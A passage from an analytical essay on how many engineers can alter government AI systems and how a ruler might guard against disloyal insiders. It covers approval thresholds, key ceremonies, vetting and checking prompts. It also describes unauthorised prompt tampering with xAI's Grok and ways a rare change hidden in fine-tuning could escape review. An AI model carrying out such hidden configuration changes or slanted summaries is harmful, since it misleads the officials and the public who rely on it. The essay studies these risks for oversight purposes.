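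ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts among those the tool had flagged, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. This is weak evidence that officials followed the list. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts, and 600 picked at random would have included about 16 of the 2,000 that the tool flagged. But two dozen is a minimum, because the VA didn't give Congress a reliable list of cancellations. ProPublica reported that Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655, and that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

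The four roles were fairly separate in this case. Trump and the agency heads set the policy, Lavingia wrote it into the prompt, and VA staff could accept or reject the output. Lavingia writes in *DOGE Days* that DOGE had no direct authority and that agency heads let it take the blame for their own unpopular decisions. He also had limited access. Security rules prevented him from installing ordinary programming tools on his government laptop, and he never got permission to deploy any of his prototypes for improving veterans' services. After he gave an interview about his work, his access was revoked without warning, 55 days into the job, according to Michigan Public (2025).

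One man wrote the tool's instructions, as the third premise suggests, but he couldn't cancel a contract or keep his own account. He would have had much more power if the VA had let the tool cancel contracts automatically.

A change to a chatbot's system prompt can reach the public without any such review. In February 2025, a cofounder of Musk's company xAI said an employee had changed the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without asking anyone, and the bot temporarily refused to use sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). In May, after Grok gave users responses about "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI said another unauthorised change had got around its code review (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

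### How many people can change the American systems

It is much easier to find out how many people use the US government's main AI systems than how many can change them. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for the platform is meant to support more than three million. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* gives users one Pentagon email address for both technical faults and general feedback. The address doesn't show how many people read the messages or whether they can change anything.

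More is public about USAi, though GSA's assessment describes the roles but not how many people fill them. Each agency can use a console to set which employees may use which models (FedTech, 2025) and to configure other settings. MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were participating in June and that another 60 were due to join by the end of the year. If every agency has at least one administrator, at least 25 people could change settings somewhere on USAi in June, and at least 85 could once the others join.

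For the head of any one agency, though, the total matters less than how many people control that agency's own settings, which could be one or two. GSA's technical staff also run the underlying platform, so a few of them might be able to affect every agency at once. The vendors still make the models, but they don't have access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents, according to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, so they would find it hard to target particular users.

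The number of people who configure the VA's AI chat tools depends on whether one counts employees who write their own prompts. The VA Office of Inspector General attributes the department's work on AI chat tools for health care to "two small teams", without giving their size. In January 2026, it had described the arrangement as an informal collaboration between two officials, MeriTalk reported. But two VA employees also built an app for sharing prompts, and by the time of the review it held 135, of which 79 were for clinical work. A bad prompt in that collection could affect many patients' notes, but only if other employees chose to use it, whereas a change to a chat tool's system prompt would affect everyone who used that tool.

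Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has sent dozens of records requests to more than fifteen agencies, asking for source code, test results and records of how they created certain AI systems. Even a full list of administrators wouldn't show how much a ruler depends on each of them, because that also depends on whether an administrator can change the system alone. GSA requires management approval before someone becomes an administrator of its USAi service, and it refers to "change control" for the configuration, but it doesn't specify whether a second person must approve each change. If an agency has ten administrators and any of them can rewrite the system prompt alone, the agency's head has to trust all ten.

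## How many disloyal people it takes, and how shared access changes the number

An agency with ten administrators could require all ten to approve every change to a prompt. No administrator could then make a harmful change alone, but any one of them could block a change the agency's head wanted.

An *unauthorised change* is a harmful change made without the ruler's approval, such as an engineer altering the housing-benefit prompt so that it approves his relatives' claims. A *blockage* is a refusal that stops the ruler from using the system as he wants, such as engineers declining to install a new prompt or renew an expiring credential when nobody else can. Switching the system off counts as an unauthorised change because one person with the right credential may be able to do it even if all his colleagues are loyal. A blockage needs enough people to keep refusing, and it may take time to hurt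 the ruler, since a system without its new prompt keeps following the old one.

Both dangers differ from influence. An engineer who talks a minister out of a policy has influence, but the minister could have ignored him. The engineer has the power to block an order only if it still fails after the minister has heard his objections and insisted.

For each system, we can count the fewest people who could make an unauthorised change and the fewest whose refusal would block authorised work. The system has a loyalty bottleneck if either number is small. If one engineer controls everything, both numbers are 1.

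### Ten thousand officials and twenty engineers

Suppose 10,000 officials each decide 100 benefit cases a year, a million in all, and each has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal. About 500 will be disloyal, and they can mishandle about 50,000 cases. If each official's loyalty is independent of the others', the number of disloyal officials will almost always be between 435 and 565.

If 20 engineers replace them, any one engineer can change how the system handles every case. If 5 percent of engineers are disloyal too, the expected number is one. The chance that all 20 are loyal is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one is disloyal and could misdirect all million cases.

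With five such engineers instead of 20, the chance that at least one is disloyal falls to 23 percent, and with one it is 5 percent. A ruler worried about unauthorised changes should therefore want as few people as possible to have full access. A ruler worried about a blockage should want more, because 20 interchangeable engineers can block him only if they all refuse, whereas a sole engineer can block him by refusing.

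### Requiring several people to agree

An *approval threshold*, written *k* of *n*, is the number of people (*k*) in a group of *n* who must agree before a change takes effect. Computers can enforce one with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. His paper *How to Share a Secret* begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

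Shamir's method uses points on a curve instead. For a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, so the line starts at 7, and it rises by 3 at each step. Five engineers each receive one point, from 10 at step one to 22 at step five. Any two of them can draw the line and read the secret at step zero. One engineer alone learns nothing, because he can draw a line through his point from any starting value. The real method uses modular arithmetic to make this exact. If the secret is a key for signing new prompts, and the AI system accepts only signed prompts, two engineers have to cooperate on every change.

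If *k* of *n* staff must sign each change, an unauthorised change needs *k* disloyal people. Blocking a change needs *n* − *k* + 1 refusers, since that leaves only *k* − 1 people willing to sign. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed staff, raising *k* makes unauthorised changes harder but blockages easier.

With a threshold of 2 of 5, the chance that at least two people are disloyal is 1, minus the chance that nobody is, minus the chance that exactly one person is:

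1 − 0.95^5 − (5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4) = 1 − 0.7738 − 0.2036 = 0.0226, or about 2.3 percent.

A blockage needs four or five refusers. If each person refuses with the same 5 percent chance, the sum is:

(5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95) + 0.05^5 = 0.00003, or 0.003 percent.

| Threshold | Disloyal people needed for an unauthorised change | Chance | Refusers needed for a blockage | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
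| 1 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |
| 2 of 20 | 2 | 26% | 19 | Practically zero |

Shamir recommends choosing *n* = 2*k* − 1, as in 3 of 5, which makes the two dangers equally hard to bring about. The last row shows that a two-person rule can increase risk when many people are eligible to approve changes. If any two of 20 engineers can approve a change, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 26 percent, about five times the risk from one engineer working alone. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear safety rules, *AFI 91-114*, require at least two authorised people to be present but also tell units to keep the total number to a minimum.

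These calculations probably overstate the danger of unauthorised changes. Two disloyal engineers might serve different enemies. They also have to find each other, and an engineer who sounds out the wrong colleague may end up in prison.

They may understate the danger of a blockage, because an engineer's chance of refusing depends on what the ruler orders. Suppose the ruler tells the engineers to cut off benefits to a town that is on strike, and each engineer has a 50 percent chance of refusing. The chance of a blockage is 19 percent if 2 of the 5 engineers must cooperate, and 50 percent if 3 must.

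### When people turn disloyal together

The calculations also treat each person's disloyalty as independent of everyone else's. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state IT standard, gives the usual reason for dividing access, which is that two people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. This is probably true, but collusion isn't always rare. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes. A thief who can act alone has no reason to recruit anyone, so the share might be higher in places where every theft needs two people. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey it also cites rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

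Indira Gandhi's murder shows how one event can make several people disloyal at once. In June 1984, the Indian prime minister sent forces against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. In October, two Sikh guards killed her, one a longstanding favourite and the other a recent arrival.

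The engineers who run a government's AI may have as much in common as Gandhi's guards did. They may work for the same contractor and share professional norms, and some may have got their jobs through friends on the team. If the ruler jails a popular colleague, they will all hear about it on the same day.

To see the effect, suppose that in nine years out of ten each of five engineers has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal. In the tenth year, the ruler does something they hate, and the chance rises to 32 percent. The average is still 5 percent. With a threshold of 2 of 5, the chance that enough engineers are disloyal to make an unauthorised change is 0.38 percent in an ordinary year and 51 percent in a bad one:

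(0.9 × 0.38%) + (0.1 × 51%) = 5.5 percent.

This is slightly worse than the 5 percent risk from a single engineer, so requiring a second signature gives the ruler no extra protection against unauthorised changes. The chance of a blockage rises about 130-fold, from 0.003 to 0.39 percent. With a threshold of 3 of 5, the chance of each danger rises from 0.12 to 1.9 percent, which is still below the 5 percent risk from a single engineer. If all five engineers always took the same side, both chances would be 5 percent at every threshold.

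Correlation can also help the ruler. If 20 engineers can each change everything alone, the same pattern lowers the chance that at least one is disloyal from 64 to 40 percent, because the disloyal engineers are concentrated in the bad years. But a bad year, such as the year of an uprising, may well be when the ruler badly needs the system to work.

An approval threshold can fail even if everybody is loyal. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan report that the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced the managers to help. If any two of five engineers can approve a change, kidnappers can choose the two whose families are easiest to reach.

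Adding people can backfire in other ways. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards might make nuclear sites less secure. One reason is that each guard may leave the work to the others, just as a second approver might sign a prompt he hasn't read. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated three of Sagan's mechanisms and found support for two, including errors that affect many guards at once. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to use, not that extra guards bring no benefit.

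### Key ceremonies and missile crews

The internet's address system has an unusually elaborate threshold. The domain name system lets a computer find the right machine when someone types a web address, and digital signatures allow software to check that nobody has altered the answer. The chain of signatures begins with one root key. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who can use it. (ICANN is the non-profit that coordinates internet names.)

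Activating the key takes at least seven people. An administrator and a witness open the safe room. One person from each of two pairs of "safe security controllers" gives access to the equipment, and three of seven "crypto officers" use their own physical keys to open safe-deposit boxes. ICANN assumes 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest and says it chose these combinations to keep the chance of finding a dishonest group below one in a million.

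The binomial sums support this. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.4 percent, so most of the protection comes from the other roles. With only one administrator and one witness, the chance that everyone needed is dishonest is about one in 11 million.

The figure depends on how independent the people are of one another, and ICANN's arrangements make a shared grievance less likely. Nobody may hold two trusted roles. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists ICANN staff, Verisign employees, representatives of the internet community and outside auditors among those at a ceremony. A pay dispute at ICANN might anger the administrator but not the community representatives.

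A blockage is much easier than the seven-person rule suggests. Five crypto officers could cause one by refusing, but so could two controllers from the same pair. If each controller independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that both members of at least one pair refuse is about 0.5 percent. ICANN could replace them or use another of its sites, so the blockage might not last.

Meeting the threshold is also slow. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* (IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root) shows that ceremonies usually happen four times a year, and Verisign prepares the request a month or two ahead. On 16 July 2025, the participants signed the keys for the quarter beginning on 1 October, 11 weeks later. If the officers had refused, ICANN would have had those weeks to find others. A government could handle routine updates to a benefit system the same way, but 11 weeks would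 be far too long to wait for a fix if a faulty prompt had stopped everyone's payments.

The US Air Force needs the required people to act together much faster to launch its Minuteman III nuclear missiles. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that both members of a launch crew must turn keys and switches together to send a "launch vote", and a launch needs votes from two separate crews. According to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the switches at one Minuteman site were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, and its crew could finish the procedure in under five minutes. That speed depends on having people always on duty, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Minuteman crews work in pairs on 24-hour shifts.

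Officers use "nuclear surety" to mean preventing a launch without the president's order, and "positive control" to mean being able to launch when he gives one. US Strategic Command defines a probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

A squadron has five launch centres, each staffed by a crew of two, and a launch needs votes from two centres. If 5 percent of officers are disloyal, both members of a crew are disloyal 0.25 percent of the time, and at least one refuses a launch order 9.75 percent of the time. The chance of two rogue crews is then 0.006 percent, and they would still need the codes. The chance that four crews fail to vote, which blocks a launch, is 0.04 percent. Using pairs instead of five officers working alone makes a rogue launch hundreds of times less likely but a blocked launch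 about 14 times more likely.

Pairs can also become careless together. In 2013, two Minuteman crews broke safety rules by leaving a blast door open while one member slept, and the Air Force punished both the commander and the deputy in each case, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

An engineer who sleeps through a 3 a.m. call delays a repair to a benefit system just as one who refuses does. If each of five engineers has a 50 percent chance of answering, a repair that needs two of them has to wait 19 percent of the time, and one that needs three has to wait half the time. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US federal computer systems, tells organisations to consider the risk of two-person approval when safety requires an immediate response. It also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

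### Who can override the threshold

NIST describes an override for emergencies such as a threat to human life, with a record of each use. The missile force has a stronger version, in which other crews can override a crew that tries to stop an authorised launch. Wiese reports that if every crew on the ground were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. This prevents ground crews from blocking the president, but he then has to trust whoever controls the aircraft.

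Somebody can usually change the threshold. At ICANN, a committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate can amend the rules, immediately if needed to stop a security breach. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) also lets the committee approve deviations if it documents them. The committee would still need somebody to open the safe-deposit boxes. A threshold enforced by software may be easier to get around. If five engineers share the key for signing prompts but one administrator can switch off the signature check, an unauthorised change takes only one person.

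The same is true if an engineer can get the result he wants by another route. Requiring three people to change the system prompt helps little if a records clerk acting alone can delete the rule that the model checks before refusing a claim.

The ruler could keep an override. Shamir describes a company that needs three shares of a secret key to sign a cheque. Each executive holds one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. A ruler with enough shares could likewise approve a new prompt even if every engineer refused. But an aide who stole his shares could approve one too, and a ruler who can't write a working prompt would still need an engineer to write it.

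## Whether a ruler can vet so few people more easily

A ruler who has to trust his engineers can vet 20 of them far more carefully than he could vet 10,000 officials. Suppose he has been spending $10 million on background checks for 10,000 officials, or $1,000 each. If 20 engineers replace them and he keeps only a fifth of the budget, he can spend $100,000 on each engineer, a hundred times as much. An investigator could then spend months on each engineer's finances, friends and former jobs.

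The ruler can also get to know the engineers himself. Spending an hour with each of 10,000 officials would take him about five years of full-time work, but he could spend an hour with every engineer in half a week.

Because there are so few posts, a ruler may be able to fill all of them with people who would suffer if he fell, such as relatives, party members, or accomplices who would go to prison under the next government. These ties can deter betrayal even when the threat of punishment doesn't. In the vizier example, a traitor who was sure of success wanted a bribe of only 1, because a fallen ruler can't punish anyone. If an engineer is the ruler's nephew and would lose property worth 10 when his uncle fell, an enemy would have to pay him 11 for the same betrayal.

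Such ties do less to prevent a betrayal that leaves the ruler in office. A ruler's nephew who diverts housing benefit to his friends keeps his property and may expect his uncle to forgive him. Knowing someone well does not guarantee his loyalty either. One of the guards who killed Indira Gandhi was a longstanding favourite of hers.

### What a polygraph would do to a team of twenty

Extra money helps only if it buys a way to tell loyal engineers from disloyal ones. The polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, gives an idea of how hard this is. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an example with 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a more accurate test than the research gave reason to expect.

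Examiners can make the test sensitive, so that it catches most spies, or lenient, so that it accuses few loyal people. The table shows the Council's results and applies the same error rates to 20 engineers, one of whom is disloyal:

| Who takes the test | Setting | Loyal people who fail | Disloyal people who fail | Disloyal people who pass | Chance that a person who fails is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
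| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Sensitive | 1,598 | 8 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Lenient | 39 | 2 | 8 | 5% |
| 20 engineers, 1 of them disloyal | Sensitive | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 21% |
| 20 engineers, 1 of them disloyal | Lenient | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 73% |

At the sensitive setting, about three loyal engineers fail, and the disloyal one has a one-in-five chance of passing. The lenient setting hardly ever fails a loyal engineer, but it raises the disloyal one's chance of passing to four in five.

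A failed test is stronger evidence against an engineer than against an employee in the Council's example only because the table assumes that disloyalty is 50 times as common among engineers, not because the group is smaller. If one engineer in 1,000 were disloyal, about three of the 20 would still fail the sensitive test, and they would almost certainly all be loyal.

Even so, a test this good would help the ruler a lot. If each of 20 engineers has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 64 percent. If the ruler dismisses everyone who fails the sensitive test, the chance that a disloyal engineer remains is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)^20, or about 18 percent. Vetting also helps when a change needs more than one engineer's approval. If two of five engineers must agree, the chance that at least two are disloyal falls from 2.3 percent to 0.15 percent once all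 five have passed the test.

But the test also leads the ruler to dismiss three loyal engineers out of 20. If each of them looks after a different ministry's systems, three ministries lose the person who understands theirs, and the ruler may need months to find replacements. The loss can be worse in a small team. Suppose three of five engineers must approve every change, so three refusals are needed to block it. Even if all five are loyal, there is an 18 percent chance that at least two fail the test. If the ruler dismisses two, any one of the remaining three can block a change.

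The ruler could investigate the people who fail instead of dismissing them, as the Council recommends for any agency that uses polygraphs. A small group is easier to vet this way, because he has about four suspects to investigate instead of 1,606. But the Council also points out that doctors can often follow a positive result on a rough screening test with a more accurate test, while the polygraph has no such follow-up. An investigator might find a bribe in a suspect's bank account. If the investigator finds nothing, the suspect may be loyal, or nobody may have offered him a bribe yet.

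Testing the suspects again would only partly solve the problem. If the errors in the two tests were independent, only about one loyal engineer in 40 would fail both, but the disloyal one would escape 36 percent of the time instead of 20. The errors probably aren't independent, because an engineer who failed the first test knows he is under suspicion when he takes the second. The Council notes that anxiety about the test can produce the same bodily responses as lying, and that truthful people whom others believe guilty may react like liars.

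Even if a polygraph can't detect lies, it can frighten people into confessing or deter them from misbehaving, as long as they believe it works. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. Engineers might be harder to fool, since they could read the Council's report.

In 2006–2007 the Energy Department, whose laboratories were the Council's main concern, cut the number of employees subject to polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This spared many loyal employees a false accusation, but it didn't make the test any better at detecting spies.

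### People who change after the check

A background check covers what a person has done, but the ruler wants to know what that person will do. The National Research Council considered this problem for job applicants. An agency may ask applicants whether they have used illegal drugs to predict whether they will reveal secrets, but the Council found no plausible theory connecting the two.

Vetting an engineer before he gets access also can't show how he will respond to the bribes he may be offered afterward. Nobody has a reason to bribe an engineer who can't alter the benefit system, but once he has the credential to do so, criminals, foreign spies and the ruler's rivals may all try.

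An engineer may also change his mind without being bribed. Suppose he joins the government because he wants claimants to get their money faster. Five years later, the ruler tells him to cut off payments to a town on strike, and he refuses. He didn't lie when he was hired, and if an investigator had asked him then whether he would obey such an order, he might not have known.

The ruler can check people repeatedly. With 20 engineers, he could review their finances every month and talk to their managers every week, which would be impractical with 10,000 officials. This should help him catch some dangers, such as an engineer going into debt after a divorce.

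But each new check can also wrongly flag loyal engineers. At the sensitive setting, a loyal engineer has a 16 percent chance of failing the polygraph. If he takes it every year and the errors are independent, he has a 58 percent chance of failing at least once in five years. If they aren't independent, the same few nervous people fail repeatedly. Either way, the ruler has to keep deciding whether to get rid of people who have done nothing wrong. The Council warned that polygraph screening could lower morale and drive away people with scarce skills, so too many checks could reduce the loyalty the ruler is trying to measure.

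### The American loyalty question

Political tests are cheaper than polygraphs but easier to cheat. In January 2025, for example, Trump ordered a hiring plan to recruit only highly skilled Americans "dedicated to the furtherance of American ideals, values, and interests". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, responded in May with four essay questions. One asked job applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" and which one or two were significant to them.

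The questions applied to all but the most junior grades, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, so they would have reached most engineers agencies hired through ordinary job adverts. Lawyers for the unions that challenged the question said it had appeared in more than 70,000 postings. The jobs included crane operator and nuclear materials courier, Raymond reported in *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*.

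An applicant who disagreed with the president could easily guess what answer the government might like. One union member swore in court that she feared an honest answer would "hurt her application", according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*. If many people felt as she did, a supportive answer was better evidence that an applicant wanted the job than that he supported the president.

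Three unions sued over the question in November 2025. They asked an appeals court to make the judge rule sooner, but it declined in June 2026, as Manganis (2026) reported in *1st Circ. Won't Order Judge To Rule On 'Loyalty' Question*. On 11 September, Judge George O'Toole ordered agencies to stop using the question. According to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026), he thought the unions were likely to show that the government has no legitimate interest in the political beliefs of civil service applicants, and that the question was "not narrowly tailored". He therefore thought it probably infringed the constitutional right to free speech and broke the law on how agencies make rules. OPM had said that the question was optional and that hiring decisions could not depend on political beliefs.

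The order isn't a final judgment, but it covers civil service job applications throughout the government until the court changes it. O'Toole refused to stop agencies from considering answers they had already collected. Four days after the ruling, at least 38 job adverts in four departments still carried the question, and one told all applicants they must answer, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Defies Judge Over ‘Loyalty’ Test for New Goons*. OPM had seven days to notify agencies of the order. By 25 September, it had replaced the question with one that dealt less with politics and more with the ability to follow instructions (Wagner 2026, *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*). News outlets don't appear to have reported an appeal.

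The new question may be closer to what a ruler needs to know, because an engineer who shares the president's politics can still refuse an order he thinks illegal, and one who voted for the other side can carry it out. But an applicant can claim to be good at following instructions as easily as he can praise an executive order.

The New Republic's *State Department Unveils Plan to Only Promote Trump Supporters* describes a harder test, in which the State Department has asked officials seeking promotion whom they voted for in the last three presidential elections. The article relies on another outlet's unnamed sources for this claim, and the department declined to comment on it. Officials can lie about their votes because the ballot is secret. The article also says that a donation to any Democrat would disqualify a candidate for promotion, and donations leave a record.

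A ruler with only 20 posts to fill could insist on evidence of loyalty that requires a large sacrifice, such as ten years of unpaid work for his party or public statements that would make an engineer unemployable under the opposition. Most impostors wouldn't make such a sacrifice. Those who would are likely to be patient people with a rich sponsor, such as foreign agents, and they are the ones the ruler most needs to catch. The National Research Council similarly worried that people can learn to control the responses a polygraph measures, and that the most serious spies have the strongest reasons to learn.

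### Fewer able candidates

A political test that is hard to fake, such as ten years of work for a party, may also exclude most of the people who could do the job, because few engineers have done that. Suppose 100 qualified engineers would accept a post, 30 of them can pass a political test, and passing is unrelated to ability. Without the test, a ruler who needs 20 engineers takes the best 20. With it, he takes the best 20 of the 30 who pass, and the weakest of them will rank about 65th out of the 100.

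The ruler faces a loyalty-competence tradeoff even if the better engineers are no more dangerous than the others, because he has ruled out 70 of the 100 candidates. This differs from Egorov and Sonin's model, in which a dictator gives up ability because an able vizier is easier to bribe. The tradeoff gets worse if the test puts off the best engineers in particular, and it may, since they have the most offers from employers who won't ask about their politics.

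A smaller team loses less ability to a loyalty test. If the ruler needs only five engineers, the weakest of them would rank about 16th out of 100 in ability, compared with fifth if there were no test. In this respect, replacing thousands of officials with a handful of engineers does make loyalty easier to secure, because a ruler who may never find 10,000 loyal and capable officials might well find five such engineers. The advantage shrinks if dozens of agencies each need their own five, because they would all be recruiting from the same 30 people.

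American law limits this kind of selection for career staff, as O'Toole's order shows. But the order concerns applicants for federal jobs, so it doesn't protect engineers at the companies that supply the government's AI models.

### Whether rulers take the trouble

When there are few engineers, a ruler can vet each one more closely, but he may be in too much of a hurry to do so. In January 2025, the US Treasury gave a member of its DOGE team access to three payment systems at its Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles payments for most federal bodies, including tax refunds and salaries. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, doesn't name him, but Government Executive (2026) found that its details matched public reporting on Marko Elez, who was 25. The team member could view, copy and print payment data and read the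 systems' source code, but he never completed the required security training or signed the department's rules of behaviour.

He was also able to do more than the Treasury intended. According to Fortune, the department first claimed that he could only read the payment system, then admitted that he had briefly been able to edit code, and later said in an employee's sworn statement that someone had granted this ability by accident. The bureau had also given him a laptop without blocking it from sending data outside the bureau, according to MeriTalk. He sent another agency unencrypted information about foreign aid payments, potentially exposing the personal details of more than 350 people, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

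Elez resigned on 6 February, after reporters found racist posts on one of his social media accounts. Whoever vetted him had either missed the posts or decided they didn't matter. Musk called for the government to rehire him.

None of this suggests that Elez was disloyal to the president. A loyalty test might not have prevented the security lapses, because they came from skipped training and careless handling of data. A ruler who vets only for loyalty can end up with engineers who damage his systems by mistake.

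The Treasury's controls also made it hard to find out what had happened. A second DOGE employee had no account of his own but could ask the bureau's staff to show him any payment data. According to the senators, the bureau couldn't list what he had seen. They also say that an audit by the Treasury's own inspector general supports the GAO's findings, although it is titled *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). The full title adds that "weaknesses and deficiencies exist".

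A similar case at OPM also involved 20 people. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that in early 2025 OPM let these people, who were connected with DOGE, into at least 14 systems, nearly always with administrator powers. Judge Denise Cote ruled in October 2026 that this was unlawful. OPM could have trained all 20 in one room before giving them any access. Instead, many did not acknowledge completing the training until weeks after they got access, and one senior adviser did not do so until April 2026, more than nine months after his access had ended, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*.

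OPM had little practical need to rush. Its former technology chief testified that the agency had granted some of the access in case DOGE might need it later, and that it could fulfil a new request within minutes. OPM's own investigation found no evidence that anyone had sent the plaintiffs' personal data outside its systems. Cote thought the agency's written rules were adequate but that its officials had ignored them, and wrote that the effectiveness of such safeguards "ultimately depends on the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce them".

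AI could make careful vetting faster, though not necessarily more accurate. An official at the agency that handles most American security clearances claims that AI can cut parts of the process from months to hours, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. If that is right, a ruler in a hurry would have less reason to skip the checks. But having few people to vet would also be less of an advantage, since he could check 10,000 officials thoroughly too.

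The US government also plans to use AI to interview some of the engineers it hires. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* describes a trial with applicants to Tech Force, which recruits technologists from private companies. AI agents on a platform called CodeSignal will ask each applicant standard questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers to evaluate. CBS News doesn't mention any questions about loyalty. The interviews help the government get through large numbers of applicants, but they give it less personal knowledge of its engineers.

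Agencies may not have to test such tools before they use them. In August 2026, OPM advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants generally isn't "high impact", the category that requires testing before use and monitoring for harm. OPM argued that an official who independently reviews the AI's work supplies his own justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly affect who gets a job even if an official makes the final choice, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

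An interviewing system also has a configuration, and whoever controls it can influence who joins the configuration staff. For example, a disloyal engineer could instruct the system to omit from its summaries any mention of complaints by a previous employer. A hiring manager could discover the omission by listening to the full recording, but he relies on summaries because he doesn't have time to do that for every applicant.

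## Whether checking the configuration can replace trusting the engineer

A ruler who can check an engineer's work has less need to know whether the engineer is loyal. If a housing minister reads a new prompt and sees that it favours one company's employees, she can reject it without testing the engineer's loyalty. The fifth premise, that the ruler can't judge the work, is true of only some parts of a configuration.

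### What a ruler can check

The table runs roughly from the easiest part to the hardest.

| Part | Who can check it | How | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anyone who can read | Read it | How the model will apply it |
| Tools, permissions and credentials | A competent administrator | Compare what the system and its staff can do with what they need to do | Misuse of a permission the system does need |
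| Data | An official who knows the subject | Look for wrong or missing documents | One missing rule among thousands |
| Logs | Security staff | Look for gaps, and compare them with records kept elsewhere | Anything the system never recorded |
| Fine-tuning | Hardly anyone | Read the training examples and test the result | Behaviour that appears only in rare cases |
| Base model | Hardly anyone, perhaps including its vendor | Test it | The same, plus whatever was in the vendor's training data |

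A minister who reads a prompt also needs to know that it is the one in use, because an engineer could show her one file and install another. An administrator she trusts can check by comparing the two files' fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single letter.

A minister can misread even a prompt written in plain language. Suppose it contains two instructions: "If you are not certain that an applicant qualifies, ask for further documents" and "Close any application whose documents have not arrived within 14 days." Both look sensible. But if the model is uncertain about 30 percent of eligible applicants, and a third of those can't get a letter from their landlord within 14 days, the office turns away 10 percent of the people it should pay, even though nothing in the prompt tells the model to refuse them. She can't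 tell from the text how often the model will be uncertain, and the engineer may not know either until he runs it.

She could find out by running 1,000 past applications through the old prompt and the new one. If the model now asks 210 of 700 eligible applicants for more documents, she needs no technical skill to see the problem.

Testing a random sample of applications works badly for rare changes. If a change affects one application in 100, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some affected applications. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance of including any is about 10 percent, and raising that to 95 percent would take a sample of about 30,000. A reviewer can catch a rare change in a prompt by reading the prompt, since an instruction to approve everyone who works for a certain company is just as visible if the company has only five employees. Fine-tuning leaves no instruction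 to read, so a rare change made that way can escape both checks.

An official can read the training examples. At one a minute, 10,000 past decisions would take him about a month. He might find every decision correct and still not know what the model had learned from them, because the engineer may have left out the lenient ones from a certain district.

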